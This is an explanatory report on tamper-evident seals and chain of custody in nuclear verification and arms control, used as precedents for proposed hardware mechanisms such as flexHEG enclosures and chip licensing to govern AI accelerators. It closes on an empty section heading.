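# Tamper-Evident Seals and Chain of Custody as Precedents for Governing AI Chips

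## How seals and chain of custody work in nuclear verification

Tamper-evident seals and chain-of-custody records help inspectors check on objects they cannot watch. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies whether states keep civil nuclear material out of weapons, has relied on seals since the 1960s. Since 2024, think tanks and researchers have proposed similar measures for the chips that run AI. Future chip inspectors, like nuclear inspectors, would be away nearly all of the time and would need to find out on each return whether anything had changed. In 2023 the IAEA had 1,367 facilities and other locations under safeguards, its term for these verification measures, and spent 14,302 days in the field, an average of about ten days per location.

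The chips in question are AI accelerators, such as data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs), which are specialised chips that companies install in large numbers to train and run AI models. They are among the few physical things in AI development that a government can count. The United States restricts exports of some advanced accelerators, and officials who enforce such rules want to know whether a chip is still where its buyer declared it. States that agreed to limit certain kinds of AI training would also have to check what the chips were doing, which is harder because a chip looks the same from outside whether its work is permitted or forbidden.

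Both fields use the same few terms. A tag is a hard-to-copy feature that identifies one object. A seal is a device meant to leave lasting evidence that something was opened, but unlike a lock, it does not keep anyone out. A good seal also needs a tag, because otherwise an intruder could replace it with an identical one and leave no evidence. Chain of custody is an unbroken, checkable record of where an object has been and who held it. Continuity of knowledge, a term from nuclear safeguards, is an inspector's justified confidence that nothing has changed since the last check.

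### One seal, from closing to replacement

The IAEA's *Safeguarding the Future*, a 2020 call for better seal designs, opens with the practical problem of how an inspector can close a container, come back three years later and know whether anyone opened it.

Inspectors first compare a facility's books with what the state has reported, then check that the material is really there. They count and weigh items, measure their radiation, and send small samples to laboratories for more exact analysis. A seal adds nothing to these findings, but it lets inspectors keep relying on them. If nobody has opened a container since March, inspectors can still use the March measurement in November, along with any error it contains.

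For about sixty years the usual device has been the metal cap seal, a copper and brass piece no larger than a coin. Each seal has a number and a unique marking, which inspectors record before they use it. To attach the seal, an inspector passes a multistranded wire around the item, threads it through the base of the seal and snaps a double copper cap on top. Inspectors often don't return for months after attaching a seal.

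On the next visit, the inspector examines both the wire and the container, because an intruder might go in through the container wall without touching the seal. If both look sound, the inspector cuts the wire, fits a new seal and takes the old one back to Vienna. The markings that prove the seal's identity are on the inside surfaces of the cap and base, hidden while the seal is closed, so an inspector in the field can establish that a seal is intact but not that it is the original. Smartt points out in *Puck and Puck/SAW Loop Seals (Final Report)*, a project of two American national laboratories, that only headquarters can establish this, after the seal has been removed. By then the inspector has left and the container has a new seal, but nobody has yet confirmed the container's recent history. Around 2020, the IAEA was distributing and verifying more than 15,000 metal cap seals a year in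 this way.

In the same year the IAEA published about 40 requirements for a successor. According to Smartt, the requirements included a unique identity, clear signs of tampering, and verification in place with few external tools. Smartt also gives a security reason for changing the design. If a type of seal stays in service for decades, adversaries have decades to practise defeating it. Defeating a seal means getting past it without leaving evidence that the inspection in use would find, and testers have done this with many designs. *The Process Of Developing A New Passive Seal For Safeguards Use* (Enders, Baird and colleagues, 2021), written by the agency's own engineers, describes balancing cost, security and usability while replacing a device "so ingrained into the culture of Safeguards".

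The IAEA showed the result, the field-verifiable passive seal, in 2022. It is made of aluminium and polycarbonate, can be fitted without tools, and needs no battery or maintenance. Its components are etched with unique patterns, which the inspector reads with a handheld device that has its own lens, light and software. Wagman describes the routine in *Small device, big effect*. When fitting the seal, the inspector enters its location and takes three reference photographs, which go to headquarters. On the return visit, the inspector photographs the seal again and compares the two sets on the spot. This meets the main demand of 2020, because inspectors no longer have to remove and open a seal to establish that it is the original.

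According to the IAEA, the handheld device also logs who attached and checked each seal, where and when, details that inspectors used to manage by hand. Each seal therefore has its own custody record. But the check now depends on the device and the stored photographs, which also have to be protected, a drawback the IAEA does not emphasize in its publicity.

The IAEA verified 27,900 seals of all kinds in 2021 and 26,000 in 2023. By Wagman's count, more than 17,000 of the 2021 seals were passive, meaning they had no electronics. The agency planned to use the new seal more widely from 2023 and eventually retire the metal one. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (August 2025) reported that the new seal was still "gradually" replacing the old one, so inspectors were using both at that time.

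### Active seals, cameras and layers

A passive seal can show an inspector that someone opened it, but not when. Active seals record the time electronically. In a common design, the device sends light through a loop of optical fibre and logs the time of any break in the light. The IAEA has begun to replace its older model, the Electronic Optical Sealing System, with the Active Universal Asymmetric Seal. By mid-2025 the new model was in eight facilities in four states, and engineers had finished designing a wireless version.

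Cameras record what happens around the container. The IAEA maintained 1,376 of them in 2023, and 165 facilities had some form of remote monitoring. Reviewing the images takes more work than recording them. The IAEA has authorised the use of deep learning to analyse images at seven Canadian facilities, and says this has substantially reduced review time. For stores with many spent-fuel casks, it has also installed laser curtains, which detect intrusion into a whole area so that inspectors do not have to seal each cask. Five facilities in four states had one by the end of 2024. Another laser system maps a cask's containment so that inspectors can verify it, in case someone has bypassed the seal by going through the cask wall.

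Using several measures together helps because they fail for different reasons. A power cut can disable a camera without affecting a seal made of wire and a metal cap, and a flaw in the cap doesn't help an intruder get past the camera. The agency recently approved a dual containment and surveillance system of this kind for a dry storage facility in Brazil. Inspectors also seal their own cameras and instruments, since a camera that the operator can open provides poor evidence about the operator. The benefit shrinks when two measures share a weakness, such as a single power supply or data link, so the number of measures is a bad guide to how strong they are together.

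These systems have also kept monitoring going when inspectors could not travel. In Ukraine, they helped the IAEA maintain continuity of knowledge at facilities its staff had trouble reaching. The agency reported availability above 99.9 per cent across all its digital cameras, electronic seals, radiation instruments and unattended monitors. That figure compares system failures with uses, so it measures reliability but not how well the equipment would withstand someone trying to deceive it.

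### When an inspector finds a broken seal

When a seal breaks, inspectors lose continuity of knowledge and can no longer carry the old measurement forward. This does not prove that anyone took material, since a forklift may have caught the wire or a worker may have opened a valve in a hurry. Inspectors must repeat the initial measurement by counting and weighing the items, using radiation detectors and taking samples if necessary. They then compare the results with the accounting records and put on a new seal. If the amounts agree, little has been lost beyond time and money.

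Civil safeguards can tolerate a cheap, imperfect seal because the plutonium or uranium is still there to be measured again. (An AI accelerator would still be there too, but the computation it ran last month would not.) Spent fuel in a closed container is hard to measure, however, and the IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) lists quantitative verification of closed containers in spent-fuel ponds among the abilities for which the agency still seeks outside support. The same list gives top priority to maintaining continuity of knowledge over transport casks without an inspector travelling along, so the agency is evidently not yet satisfied with how it monitors material in transit, despite six decades of sealing stationary items.

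Measuring again also requires the state to let inspectors in. On 29 January 2026 the IAEA (2026) wrote to Iran about declared nuclear facilities affected by military attacks. It warned that without reports on their status and access to verify them, it would be unable to conclude that nobody had diverted declared material. In June its Director General told the IAEA's board (2026) that the agency had stopped all field verification in Iran in February. No seal design would have helped, because the agency had lost both its current knowledge and the means of restoring it. Seals also do not help with facilities that a state never declared.

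### Warheads: sealing what inspectors may not see

In arms control, inspectors mostly cannot fall back on measuring again. A warhead's design is secret, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-armed states to help others acquire weapons, so an inspector from a state without them must not learn how the object works. In 2007, Norway and the United Kingdom began testing how such an inspection might work. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) is the two countries' own account of the main exercise, held in Norway in June 2009. The countries swapped roles. Norwegians played Torland, a nuclear-armed state dismantling a gravity bomb, and British experts played the inspectors from Luvania, a state without nuclear weapons. Radioactive cobalt stood in for the plutonium.

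The inspectors first swept the dismantlement area with gamma and neutron detectors to check for hidden material, then immediately put tags and seals on the inside of the facility. From then on they monitored everyone and everything going in or out. For sealed containers that the hosts declared to hold the bomb or its parts, they used an information barrier, a detector joined to a processing unit that showed a green light if the declared type of radioactive material was present and a red light if it was not, and then deleted the data. They checked all other containers with ordinary detectors and let them leave only if they held no radioactive material. Custody therefore required the inspectors both to track the declared bomb and its parts and to make sure that no part left in anything else.

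Security rules required the inspectors to use seals supplied by the hosts, which raised concerns about duplicates. Shortly before using each seal, the inspectors added their own glitter in an adhesive and photographed the result. The flakes settled at random, so even the person who applied them could not reproduce the pattern. The inspectors later compared old and new photographs by switching rapidly between them, so that any difference would show up as a flicker.

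American laboratories had worked on the same principle for weapons limited by treaty. Sandia National Laboratories developed a tag of reflective crystals in a clear coating. A reading device lit the tag from several angles and recorded the pattern of glints. Others tried to use the microscopic roughness of the weapon's own surface, so that inspectors would have nothing to attach. Such tags can make a numerical limit easier to verify. If every permitted missile is tagged, an inspector who finds one untagged missile has found a violation without counting the rest. Participants in a later walkthrough exercise of the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification (IPNDV) counted tags and seals among established inspection technologies.

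The glitter worked well in 2009, but the seals under it were less successful. Some peeled off the painted walls, and inspectors had trouble photographing those in awkward corners. There were so many seals that applying and checking them was slow, and inspectors could hardly seal the vehicles to their satisfaction. Norway and the United Kingdom judged that the arrangement might be adequate for a short time, but they wanted new ideas for longer periods because a host with "all the resources of a State party" could exploit any vulnerability.

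The inspectors nonetheless reported an unbroken chain of custody and high confidence that the declared objects had passed through the declared process. This was a fair result for a first attempt, but the conditions were easy. The inspectors called the hosts' cooperation exemplary, the cameras were only notional, and nobody authenticated the equipment that the hosts supplied. The two governments also identified several points where a dishonest host could have diverted material or deceived the instruments. They had shown that the procedures fitted together in a working facility, but not that they would withstand a state determined to cheat.

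A deeper problem was that none of the measures could confirm that the object the hosts first presented was a bomb of the declared type. The governments called this the initialization problem. In civil safeguards, a seal is useful because inspectors have first measured the item, but here they had only a green light and some redacted documents. If a seal had broken, they would have had to rely on the same green light, which any object with enough of the right material would produce. By 2015 the partners had improved the barrier so that, in a laboratory, it could be used to determine whether plutonium was weapons grade. This narrows which objects could pass, but it still does not identify a warhead.

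Secrecy affected the seals themselves in a further exercise in December 2010, this time with the British hosting Norwegian inspectors at an Atomic Weapons Establishment site. The inspectors were to consider how they would seal the containers in a future dismantlement, and could try possible seals on one. But the hosts would not discuss how that type of container was built. Norway and the United Kingdom reported in *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) that the inspectors therefore could not work out how effective the seals would be or where they were vulnerable.

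## How seals and tamper-resistant devices have fared under attack

The Norwegian inspectors could not study how their seals might fail. Since the 1990s, a Vulnerability Assessment Team led by the physicist Roger Johnston had been studying seal failures at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons for the United States. The team looked for ways to defeat seals, tested the attacks, and published the results without the methods.

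### The Los Alamos tests

In the mid-1990s the team examined 94 types of seal, most of them widely used in industry and the US government. Twenty-eight were adhesive tapes, only three were electronic, and most of the others were plastic, wire, cable and bolt seals. Johnston and Garcia, in *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, report that the team devised one to three ways to defeat each type, 132 in all, and demonstrated every one.

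On average, defeating a seal took one person 4.3 minutes and cost $56 in tools, supplies and services. The fastest defeat took three seconds and the slowest 125 minutes. A seal's price was almost unrelated to its defeat time, with a correlation of r = 0.08, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Each extra dollar in price went with less than a second of added defeat time on average.

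By 2006 the team had studied 244 types of seal in detail. *Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006) reports a mean attack time of 1.4 minutes and a median of 43 seconds, and price still hardly mattered (r = 0.10). This mean is not comparable with the earlier, higher one, because it covers only the fastest attack on each seal, whereas the earlier one covers all 132 defeats (Johnston, Warner and colleagues, 2006, *New Tamper-Indicating Seals*). The times also include only the attacker's work at the container, not any preparation beforehand (Johnston, *Research on Improving Cargo Security*).

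Forty-six of the 244 seal types were in use somewhere for nuclear safeguards. Johnston had not yet seen a seal, including these, that required a sophisticated attack to defeat. The tests predate the seal the IAEA introduced in 2022, so they are not evidence about that design, but they support the agency's reasons for wanting a new one. Johnston (2001), in *Tamper-indicating seals for nuclear disarmament and hazardous waste management*, had already noted that few seals seemed to be designed for disarmament.

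### How far the results reach

The attack times are for people who had practised. The team took a median of only 12 minutes to think of an attack that eventually worked, but its members often needed much longer to become good at it. They also judged each seal against its usual inspection, so a bad result could reflect a weak inspection as much as a weak seal.

In *Analyzing Vulnerability Results for Tags and Tamper-Indicating Seals*, Johnston and Garcia grade defeats by how hard an inspector would have to look to find them. Defeats in the lowest grade get past the normal inspection. Those in higher grades also get past an unusually careful look at the outside of the seal, or an inspector who opens it and studies the inside. Those in the top grade would survive the best available forensic analysis. Of 289 defeats on 198 types of seal, the team put about 15 per cent in the top grade because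 it knew of no method that would reveal them. Closer examination should therefore have exposed most of the others, which supports laboratory checks of the kind the IAEA gave its metal seals in Vienna.

It is less certain that working inspectors would have missed the rest. The organisations that paid for assessments were rarely willing to fund rigorous blind tests, and usually settled for a description or a demonstration. Inspectors who did take part knew something was going on, and managers often sent their best ones. Other constraints made the seals look better than they were. Clients often gave the team a single sample and wanted it back undamaged, whereas a real adversary could collect dozens because most manufacturers gave them away.

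Most seals also have fences, guards or alarms around them. Los Alamos National Laboratory said in a press release that defeating a seal does not automatically mean the security programme has failed.

Johnston and colleagues estimated that 60 per cent of the attacks had simple, inexpensive countermeasures and that another 27 per cent had feasible ones that were harder or more expensive. The remedy was usually to change how people installed and checked the seal. For example, few inspectors had a genuine seal to compare with the one they were checking, and companies that threw away used seals carelessly were supplying parts to counterfeiters.

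Yet users almost never made such changes, according to *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002). Some managers thought that accepting a recommendation would mean admitting past negligence. Others asked anxiously whether there was a simple fix, relaxed on hearing that there was, and never put it in place. Manufacturers had a reason not to publish countermeasures, since doing so would also reveal the weakness.

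### The inspector

Defeating a seal, unlike defeating a lock, is mostly a matter of fooling a person. At a conference on security seals in Santa Barbara in March 2006, Sonia Trujillo of the Los Alamos team tested how well experts could detect tampering. She tampered with nine of thirty food and drug products by simple means, then asked 71 tamper-detection experts (72 by Johnston's count) to examine ten products each and pick exactly three that they thought she had altered.

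The experts were right about three times in ten, which was no better than chance. *Security Printing and Seals*, a chapter of the computer scientist Ross Anderson's 2020 textbook on security engineering, adds that most of them took significantly longer than the four seconds per product they were supposed to take. The result does not apply directly to an inspector with reference photographs and a checklist, because consumer packaging differs from a safeguards seal and an inspection takes more than a few seconds. However, the experts knew that some of the products had been altered, whereas an inspector on a routine visit usually expects to find nothing.

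Inspectors can also err by being too suspicious. In another Los Alamos experiment, volunteers looked for forgeries among impressions of clay seals made by ancient methods. They were wrong nearly a third of the time, and they called too many impressions fake even though they knew that the great majority were genuine. The forgeries were on average 7.5 to 9.5 per cent smaller than the originals, but nobody had told the volunteers what to look for. An inspector who is quicker to suspect tampering will miss fewer attacks but make more false accusations, each of which can cause a diplomatic incident under a treaty.

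Accidental damage makes it even harder to judge whether a broken seal is a sign of tampering. Anderson gives the example of seals on truck speed limiters, which often break when someone steam-cleans the engine. Drivers therefore know that they won't be prosecuted if a broken seal is the only evidence.

People who check banknotes distinguish three levels of inspection: by the untrained public, by trained inspectors in the field, and by the issuer's laboratory. Forgers can usually fool the public but not the laboratory, so they and the issuers compete mainly over whether a note can fool a trained inspector, who has only portable equipment. A chip inspector visiting a data centre would be in much the same position. Better instruments help, but they can also make inspectors less observant. Johnston found that inspectors of electronic seals tended to trust the electronic reader even when the seal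 showed obvious physical signs of tampering.

### Seals that hold a secret

Johnston's team thought most seals shared a basic flaw. A conventional seal must preserve evidence of an intrusion until someone inspects it, which gives the intruder time to repair the damage or fit a replacement. The team's alternative, the "anti-evidence" seal, stores a secret from installation and erases the secret when it detects an intrusion. The inspector therefore checks for something that only an undisturbed seal can still produce.

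One prototype, the Time Trap, contained $8 worth of parts and sat inside a container. When switched on, it chose a random key and used it to calculate a new two-letter code every minute. Its display stayed blank until a sensor detected that someone had opened the container. The device then erased the key within microseconds and permanently displayed the time of opening and the code for that minute. An inspector who opened an undisturbed container at 14:15 would see that time and a code that anyone with a copy of the key could check. An intruder who had opened the container the night before could replace the seal with a perfect copy, but would not know which code the copy should show at 14:15.

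With 13 possible letters in each position, the intruder had one chance in 169 of guessing the secret. A longer secret of four bytes would cut the chance to one in 4.3 billion.

The code also shows whether the inspector checked the seal. Inspectors with thousands of containers to check may be tempted to report on seals they never visited, a practice called "gundecking", after an old naval word for shirking. With an anti-evidence seal, they have to bring back a code they could not have made up.

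These odds apply only to guessing, and are irrelevant if the sensor misses the intrusion or an attacker can extract the key before the seal erases it. Electronic seals also can't reliably distinguish a flat battery from tampering.

### Chips in an opponent's hands

Banks protected the keys behind customers' PINs by keeping them in a computer inside a safe. Opening the lid cut the power to the memory and erased the keys. *Tamper Resistance* (Anderson and Kuhn, 1996) examined how well such devices and the much smaller security chips in smartcards withstood attack.

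Researchers have used a classification of attackers that IBM published with its own security products. Class I attackers are clever outsiders with limited knowledge of the system and only moderately sophisticated equipment. Class II attackers are knowledgeable insiders with specialised training, good tools and potential access to most of the system. Class III attackers are funded organisations that can assemble teams of specialists and buy the most advanced instruments. A government trying to deceive a treaty partner would be in class III.

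Anderson and Kuhn thought the critical question was whether an attacker could get unsupervised access to a device, meaning as much unobserved time with it as the attack required. Without such access, fairly simple protection may be enough. A maintenance engineer could have extracted the keys from the banks' device over a couple of visits, but the banks kept it under observation in a computer room and closely controlled service visits. A pay-television subscriber, by contrast, had the smartcard at home and could buy several more to practise on.

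Working in a student laboratory, Kuhn defeated a processor from a range that a European signals security agency had called the most secure on general sale. The work took less than three months and required about $300 of equipment besides an ordinary personal computer. Under IBM's scheme, this was a class I attack.

They were more pessimistic about stopping class III attackers. A senior government agency official who read an early draft confirmed that nobody could keep the contents of a chip from a capable, motivated opponent. At most, a designer could make the attack slower and more expensive.

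Their advice was therefore to design systems that could survive the loss of a moderate number of devices. The damage from a single break depends largely on whether the devices share a secret. Many pay-television cards held the same key, so a pirate who broke one could produce any number of counterfeits, whereas a thief who breaks a bank card can rob only one account. The cost of repeating an attack also matters. In the Los Alamos tests, the tools for a first attack on a seal cost $78 on average, but each further attack on the same type cost 62 cents. A state that wanted to misuse thousands of AI accelerators would care much more about the second figure, so giving each chip its own key helps only if every key is expensive to extract.

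Anderson and Kuhn also wanted hostile testing, in which independent teams try to break a device before anyone relies on it. They contrasted banks, which resisted outside review, with the nuclear weapons community, where competing laboratories attacked each other's designs. Even with this testing, the military backed up the devices with armed guards and surprise inspections.

### Sensors built for a hostile host

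Anderson and Kuhn knew of only two tamper-resistant packages designed to withstand a class III opponent with unsupervised access, and both came from arms control. One was a set of missile sensors for verifying SALT II, the 1979 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their long-range nuclear weapons. Those sensors never went into service. The other was a package of seismometers that was put into service to detect underground nuclear tests on the monitored state's territory.

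Engineers put the seismometers in a steel tube, lowered it into a drill hole and filled the hole with concrete. This made the instruments hard to reach, and anyone trying to dig them out would shake the ground, which the seismometers would register with fairly high probability. The host had physical possession of the site, but random inspections meant its access was not fully unsupervised. It could never be sure of enough undisturbed time to get at the sensors and hide the traces.

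The data still had to reach the monitoring state unaltered. *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, a paper on work at Sandia National Laboratories, treats forgery, modification and retransmission of the data as a separate problem. It also requires a system that the host and the monitor can both trust while each presumes the other is deceitful.

Few other devices can be protected this way. A seismometer can sit in concrete for years, and the sensing it does as its normal job would also detect drilling. An AI accelerator needs power, cooling and occasional repair, and its normal operation wouldn't detect drilling, so its enclosure would need separate sensors.

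### Hardware since 1996

Tamper-resistant hardware is usually judged against FIPS 140, a US government standard for devices that store and use cryptographic keys. The first version, from 1994, set four levels of security. Level 1 requires little physical protection, and level 2 requires a seal, coating or other feature that shows tampering. To certify a device at the middle levels, makers typically cast the sensitive parts in hard, opaque resin, so that an attacker has to cut or drill through it, which should leave marks. At level 4, the device has to detect an intrusion from any direction and erase its keys.

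There is a wide gap between levels 3 and 4 of the standard. *Tamper Resistance*, a chapter in Anderson's textbook, explains that IBM engineers had proposed six levels, but the standard adopted only the first three and the sixth, which became level 4. Experts often found level 3 devices easy to attack, and many of the better commercial products fell between the two levels. The current version, FIPS 140-3, took effect in 2019 and takes its requirements from international standards.

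Level 4 hardware has a good record. The first commercial product to reach it was the IBM 4758, a processor that banks used to protect PINs. Anderson and his students spent much of 2000 to 2005 trying to break it and never found a way through the hardware. But they found flaws in the banking software running on it that could make it leak keys or PINs despite its strong enclosure.

Sensitive alarms can also disable a device that isn't under attack. A device that erases its keys when it gets too cold may not survive ordinary air freight, because an aircraft hold can fall to −40 °C. Anderson's group bought security modules online and found that they no longer worked when they arrived. Meanwhile, the distinctions between IBM's classes of attacker have blurred, since outsiders can now rent chip-analysis equipment that was once limited to well-funded laboratories for about a hundred dollars an hour.

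Many newer processors offer confidential computing, which shields a program and its data from the machine's operator. They also provide attestation, in which the device signs a statement about what it is or what it has run, using a key held in its hardware. Studies including *Proof of Cloud* (2025), *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) and *Attestable Audit* (2026) report that an attacker with physical possession of such a machine can break these protections. In one reported case, the attacker forged attestations with equipment costing less than a thousand dollars.

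## Proposals to seal AI accelerators

The buyer of an AI accelerator houses, powers and repairs it, often in a country where the government that wants to check on it has no staff. Since 2024 researchers have studied features, called hardware-enabled mechanisms, that chipmakers could add to report on or limit a chip's use under those conditions. The early proposals were mainly about enforcing export controls, and the later ones were more about agreements between states that distrust each other.

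### The 2024 reports

In January 2024, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Secure, Governable Chips*, which proposes a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would check that the chip had up-to-date firmware (the low-level code that runs a device) and, where the rules required one, a current operating licence from the manufacturer or a regulator. If either was missing, the module would stop the chip from operating. A regulator could refuse to renew the licence of a buyer who had broken an export agreement.

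Many chips already have similar features. Phones use them to keep out unauthorised apps, and Google uses them to remotely check that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. But CNAS warned that manufacturers don't usually design the commercial versions to withstand a well-resourced attacker who has the hardware. How much protection is enough depends on the setting, and CNAS considered three: minimally, covertly and openly adversarial.

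CNAS suggested starting with firmware licences for chips exported to places where buyers might divert them. Tamper-evident devices would come next, and CNAS thought they could be enough where inspectors can visit occasionally. Later generations of chips would have full "tamper-proofing", which would reduce the need for visits. CNAS estimated that leading firms could develop adequate hardware security in 18 months to four years. It also proposed a public prize for finding vulnerabilities in existing chips, a form of the hostile testing that Anderson and Kuhn had wanted. In December 2024, CNAS called for research funding and a promise to exempt hardware with a defined set of security features from new export restrictions.

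RAND, another American research organisation, published the working paper *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* in the same month as the first CNAS report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026), a survey of 20 mechanisms, describes two of RAND's. Under Offline Licensing, a GPU with an expired licence would fall to 1 per cent of its computing performance. Under Fixed Set, a chip could exchange data at high speed only with an authorised group of other chips, which would make it harder to build a large training cluster from diverted chips. In passages that Ansari quotes, RAND warned that the security features of Nvidia's H100 accelerator "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack", and that more research was needed on how to keep such mechanisms secure in an adversary's possession.

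*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a licence of this kind that uses cryptographic keys. Each key unlocks a set amount of computation, after which the chip stops or slows down until its operator obtains another. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, Petrie (2024) describes the simplest version, which uses firmware. Firmware is quick to deploy, but it relies on whatever physical protection the chip already has.

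A later design would build thousands of small security blocks into the chip as off-switches, each controlling some logic the chip needs. According to Ansari, each block would have fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would add about half a per cent to the 80 billion on an H100. When a block's allowance ran out, it would halt the logic it controlled, and the chip would begin to malfunction. Defeating one block would not be enough to remove the restriction. But the blocks would be spread across the chip without a protective boundary, and Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors leave enough room for defences against attackers who measure or disturb a circuit from outside.

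### Inside the flexHEG design

The most detailed proposal for an enclosure is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a device that could take the place of a trusted third party between states. A state could use it to prove that it had trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computation, while keeping the model and the exact amount secret. The information barrier that Norway and the United Kingdom used in 2009 had a similar purpose.

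A flexHEG device would include a guarantee processor, a small auxiliary processor between the AI chip and the outside world. It would read the data and instructions going in and out, check them against the agreed rule, and sign a certificate if the chip had complied. The processor's design would be open source, and auditors could compare it with scans of randomly chosen processors, so states would not have to take the processor on trust. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) also considers using three processors from different manufacturers and taking a majority vote, so that one doctored processor could not decide the result.

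They consider the network interface controller, which connects an accelerator to the wider cluster, the most promising location for third parties to develop. Some data-centre owners already replace this component with their own. A guarantee processor there could also track data between accelerators, which is important because any one accelerator in a large training run may appear to be doing only ordinary matrix multiplication.

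All this would be useless if the owner could open the device and rewire it, so a secure enclosure would surround the chip, its memory and the guarantee processor. In one version, the enclosure wall contains a fine conductive mesh. Sensors monitor the mesh's electrical resistance or capacitance, which changes if someone cuts or drills through it. A battery keeps the sensors working when the power is off.

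The mesh could also act as a physically unclonable function (PUF), a structure whose random manufacturing variations yield a secret key. The device would derive the key from measurements of the mesh each time the key was needed. Damage would change the measurements, so the device could no longer produce the key or sign certificates. The anti-evidence seal from Los Alamos worked on much the same principle. A PUF needs no battery, but it may take seconds to detect a breach that active sensors would catch in milliseconds. The key also has to pass through the device's circuits during use, and a well-equipped attacker might read it there.

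When the sensors detected a breach, the device would erase its keys and could also destroy the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne describe capacitors that would send a damaging voltage through the chip, thousands or millions of one-time switches that would permanently alter its circuits, and, more experimentally, a layer of material that would burn the chip. Engineers could add the capacitors to existing accelerators, but the switches would have to be part of the chip from the start. Petrie and colleagues would keep the whole tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely, since few states would install a system that let a rival destroy their data centres from abroad.

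### Claims about the past, promises about the future

Whether a device needs to destroy itself depends on what its owner wants to prove. Petrie and Aarne distinguish covert adversaries, who want to avoid being caught, from overt adversaries, who are willing to break the rules openly.

Suppose a state claims that its accelerators trained no model above an agreed size last year. If inspectors find the enclosures intact, they can rely on the signed records inside. If they find that someone has opened one, they can reject everything that device has signed since the last good inspection and ask for an explanation. Either way, they learn whether anyone tampered with the devices before they accept the claim, so tamper evidence is enough. Each device could also send a regular signal that all is well, and inspectors could investigate any device whose signal stopped instead of waiting for the next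 visit.

Seals on accelerators, like nuclear seals, can reveal that a state has broken a promise about next year but cannot stop it from doing so. The state could open every enclosure on 1 January, disconnect the guarantee processors and start training. Inspectors might know the same day, but the forbidden training would already be under way. Only a response that disables the accelerator before anyone can bypass the controls makes such a promise hard to break.

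### Heat, repairs and false alarms

One Nvidia B200, a leading accelerator in 2025, gives off 1,200 watts of heat, according to Petrie and Aarne. An enclosure wall between the chip and its cooler would have to be very thin and conduct heat well. If the wall went around the cooler instead, it would need openings for air or liquid, which could also let in a tool. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling air openings with a metallised foam that blocks any straight path, and using radio measurements to detect changes in its shape. A liquid-cooled device could keep its coolant in a closed loop and pass the heat to a second loop at the wall.

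Repairs are harder to reconcile with sealing. For security, a sealed enclosure should stay closed, but accelerators fail. If each had a 5 per cent chance of failing in a year (an illustrative figure), the chance of an enclosure needing repair that year would be 5 per cent for a single accelerator, about 19 per cent for a tray of four and more than 97 per cent for a rack of 72. A sealed rack would therefore need spare accelerators inside. Spares are easier to use in systems where every accelerator connects through central switches than in grids like those of Google's own AI chips, where one failed device disrupts the routes between others.

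Large enclosures are quicker to design because they don't have to fit closely around a particular chip, and a manufacturer could build them to the standard dimensions of a tray or rack. A small enclosure gives an attacker less surface to work on, and getting inside the chip itself usually takes specialised equipment. But more data then travels outside the protected area, where the device has to encrypt it. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that an H100 would use about 11 per cent of its computing power to encrypt all traffic with its main memory, about 3 per cent to encrypt the fast links between accelerators, and about 0.5 per cent to encrypt the slower connection towards the wider network. They favour putting a smaller enclosure inside a larger one, which would keep tools away from it.

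False alarms matter more when the response is severe. If 100,000 sealed accelerators each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm in a year, again an invented rate, the operator would have about 100 false alarms. Those would require 100 extra inspections if the seals only recorded tampering, but would ruin 100 accelerators if the response were destructive. Less sensitive sensors would ruin fewer accelerators by mistake but make it easier for an intruder to go undetected.

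These difficulties help explain why Petrie and Aarne proposed starting with a tamper-evident enclosure adapted from existing seals, locks and cameras. They thought the enclosure could be ready in one to three years, and hoped to have complete systems in use by 2027, in time for the large data centres that companies planned to build. In April 2026 Ansari wrote that nobody had yet fabricated the flexHEG or embedded off-switch designs or tested them against physical attack.

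### Would inspectors notice mass tampering?

Petrie and Aarne accept that testers have defeated older seals, but argue that it would probably be difficult to tamper with a large fraction of a data centre's accelerators undetected. A simple sampling model can test this. Suppose the owner has tampered with a share *f* of the devices, inspectors examine *n* of them at random, and *p* is their chance of recognising tampering on a tampered device. Each examination has a probability *pf* of finding tampering, so the chance that at least one does is about 1 − (1 − *pf*)^*n*. The table gives the result for 300 examinations. The values of *f* and *p* are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for AI accelerators.

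| Share of devices tampered with | Inspectors always recognise it (*p* = 1) | One time in five (*p* = 0.2) | One time in a hundred (*p* = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 26% | 6% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 95% | 45% | 3% |
| 10% | over 99.9% | 99.8% | 26% |

The argument holds when tampering is widespread and inspectors have a fair chance of recognising it. If 1 per cent of devices are affected and inspectors have a one-in-five chance of recognising tampering in each, they would need to examine about 1,500 devices for a 95 per cent chance of detecting any, compared with 300 if recognition were certain. If the method leaves no trace they can find, the chance is zero however many they examine. Johnston and Garcia knew of some defeats of this kind, but in ordinary seals rather than electronic enclosures.

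The formula also assumes that examinations are independent, which overstates the chance of detection. An owner who tampered with 1,000 accelerators would probably use the same method on all of them. If there is a one-in-five chance that the inspection procedure can reveal that method at all, 300 examinations give a detection chance of about 19 per cent, rather than the formula's 45 per cent, and further examinations can never raise it above 20 per cent. In that case, taking a few devices apart in a laboratory might help more than examining another thousand from outside.

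How many devices the owner must alter depends on the purpose. Training a large model in secret takes many accelerators, which helps the inspectors, since even 1 per cent of a 100,000-accelerator data centre is 1,000 devices. Forging records could require altering far fewer devices, or only one if they all shared a signing key.

### What an intact seal cannot show

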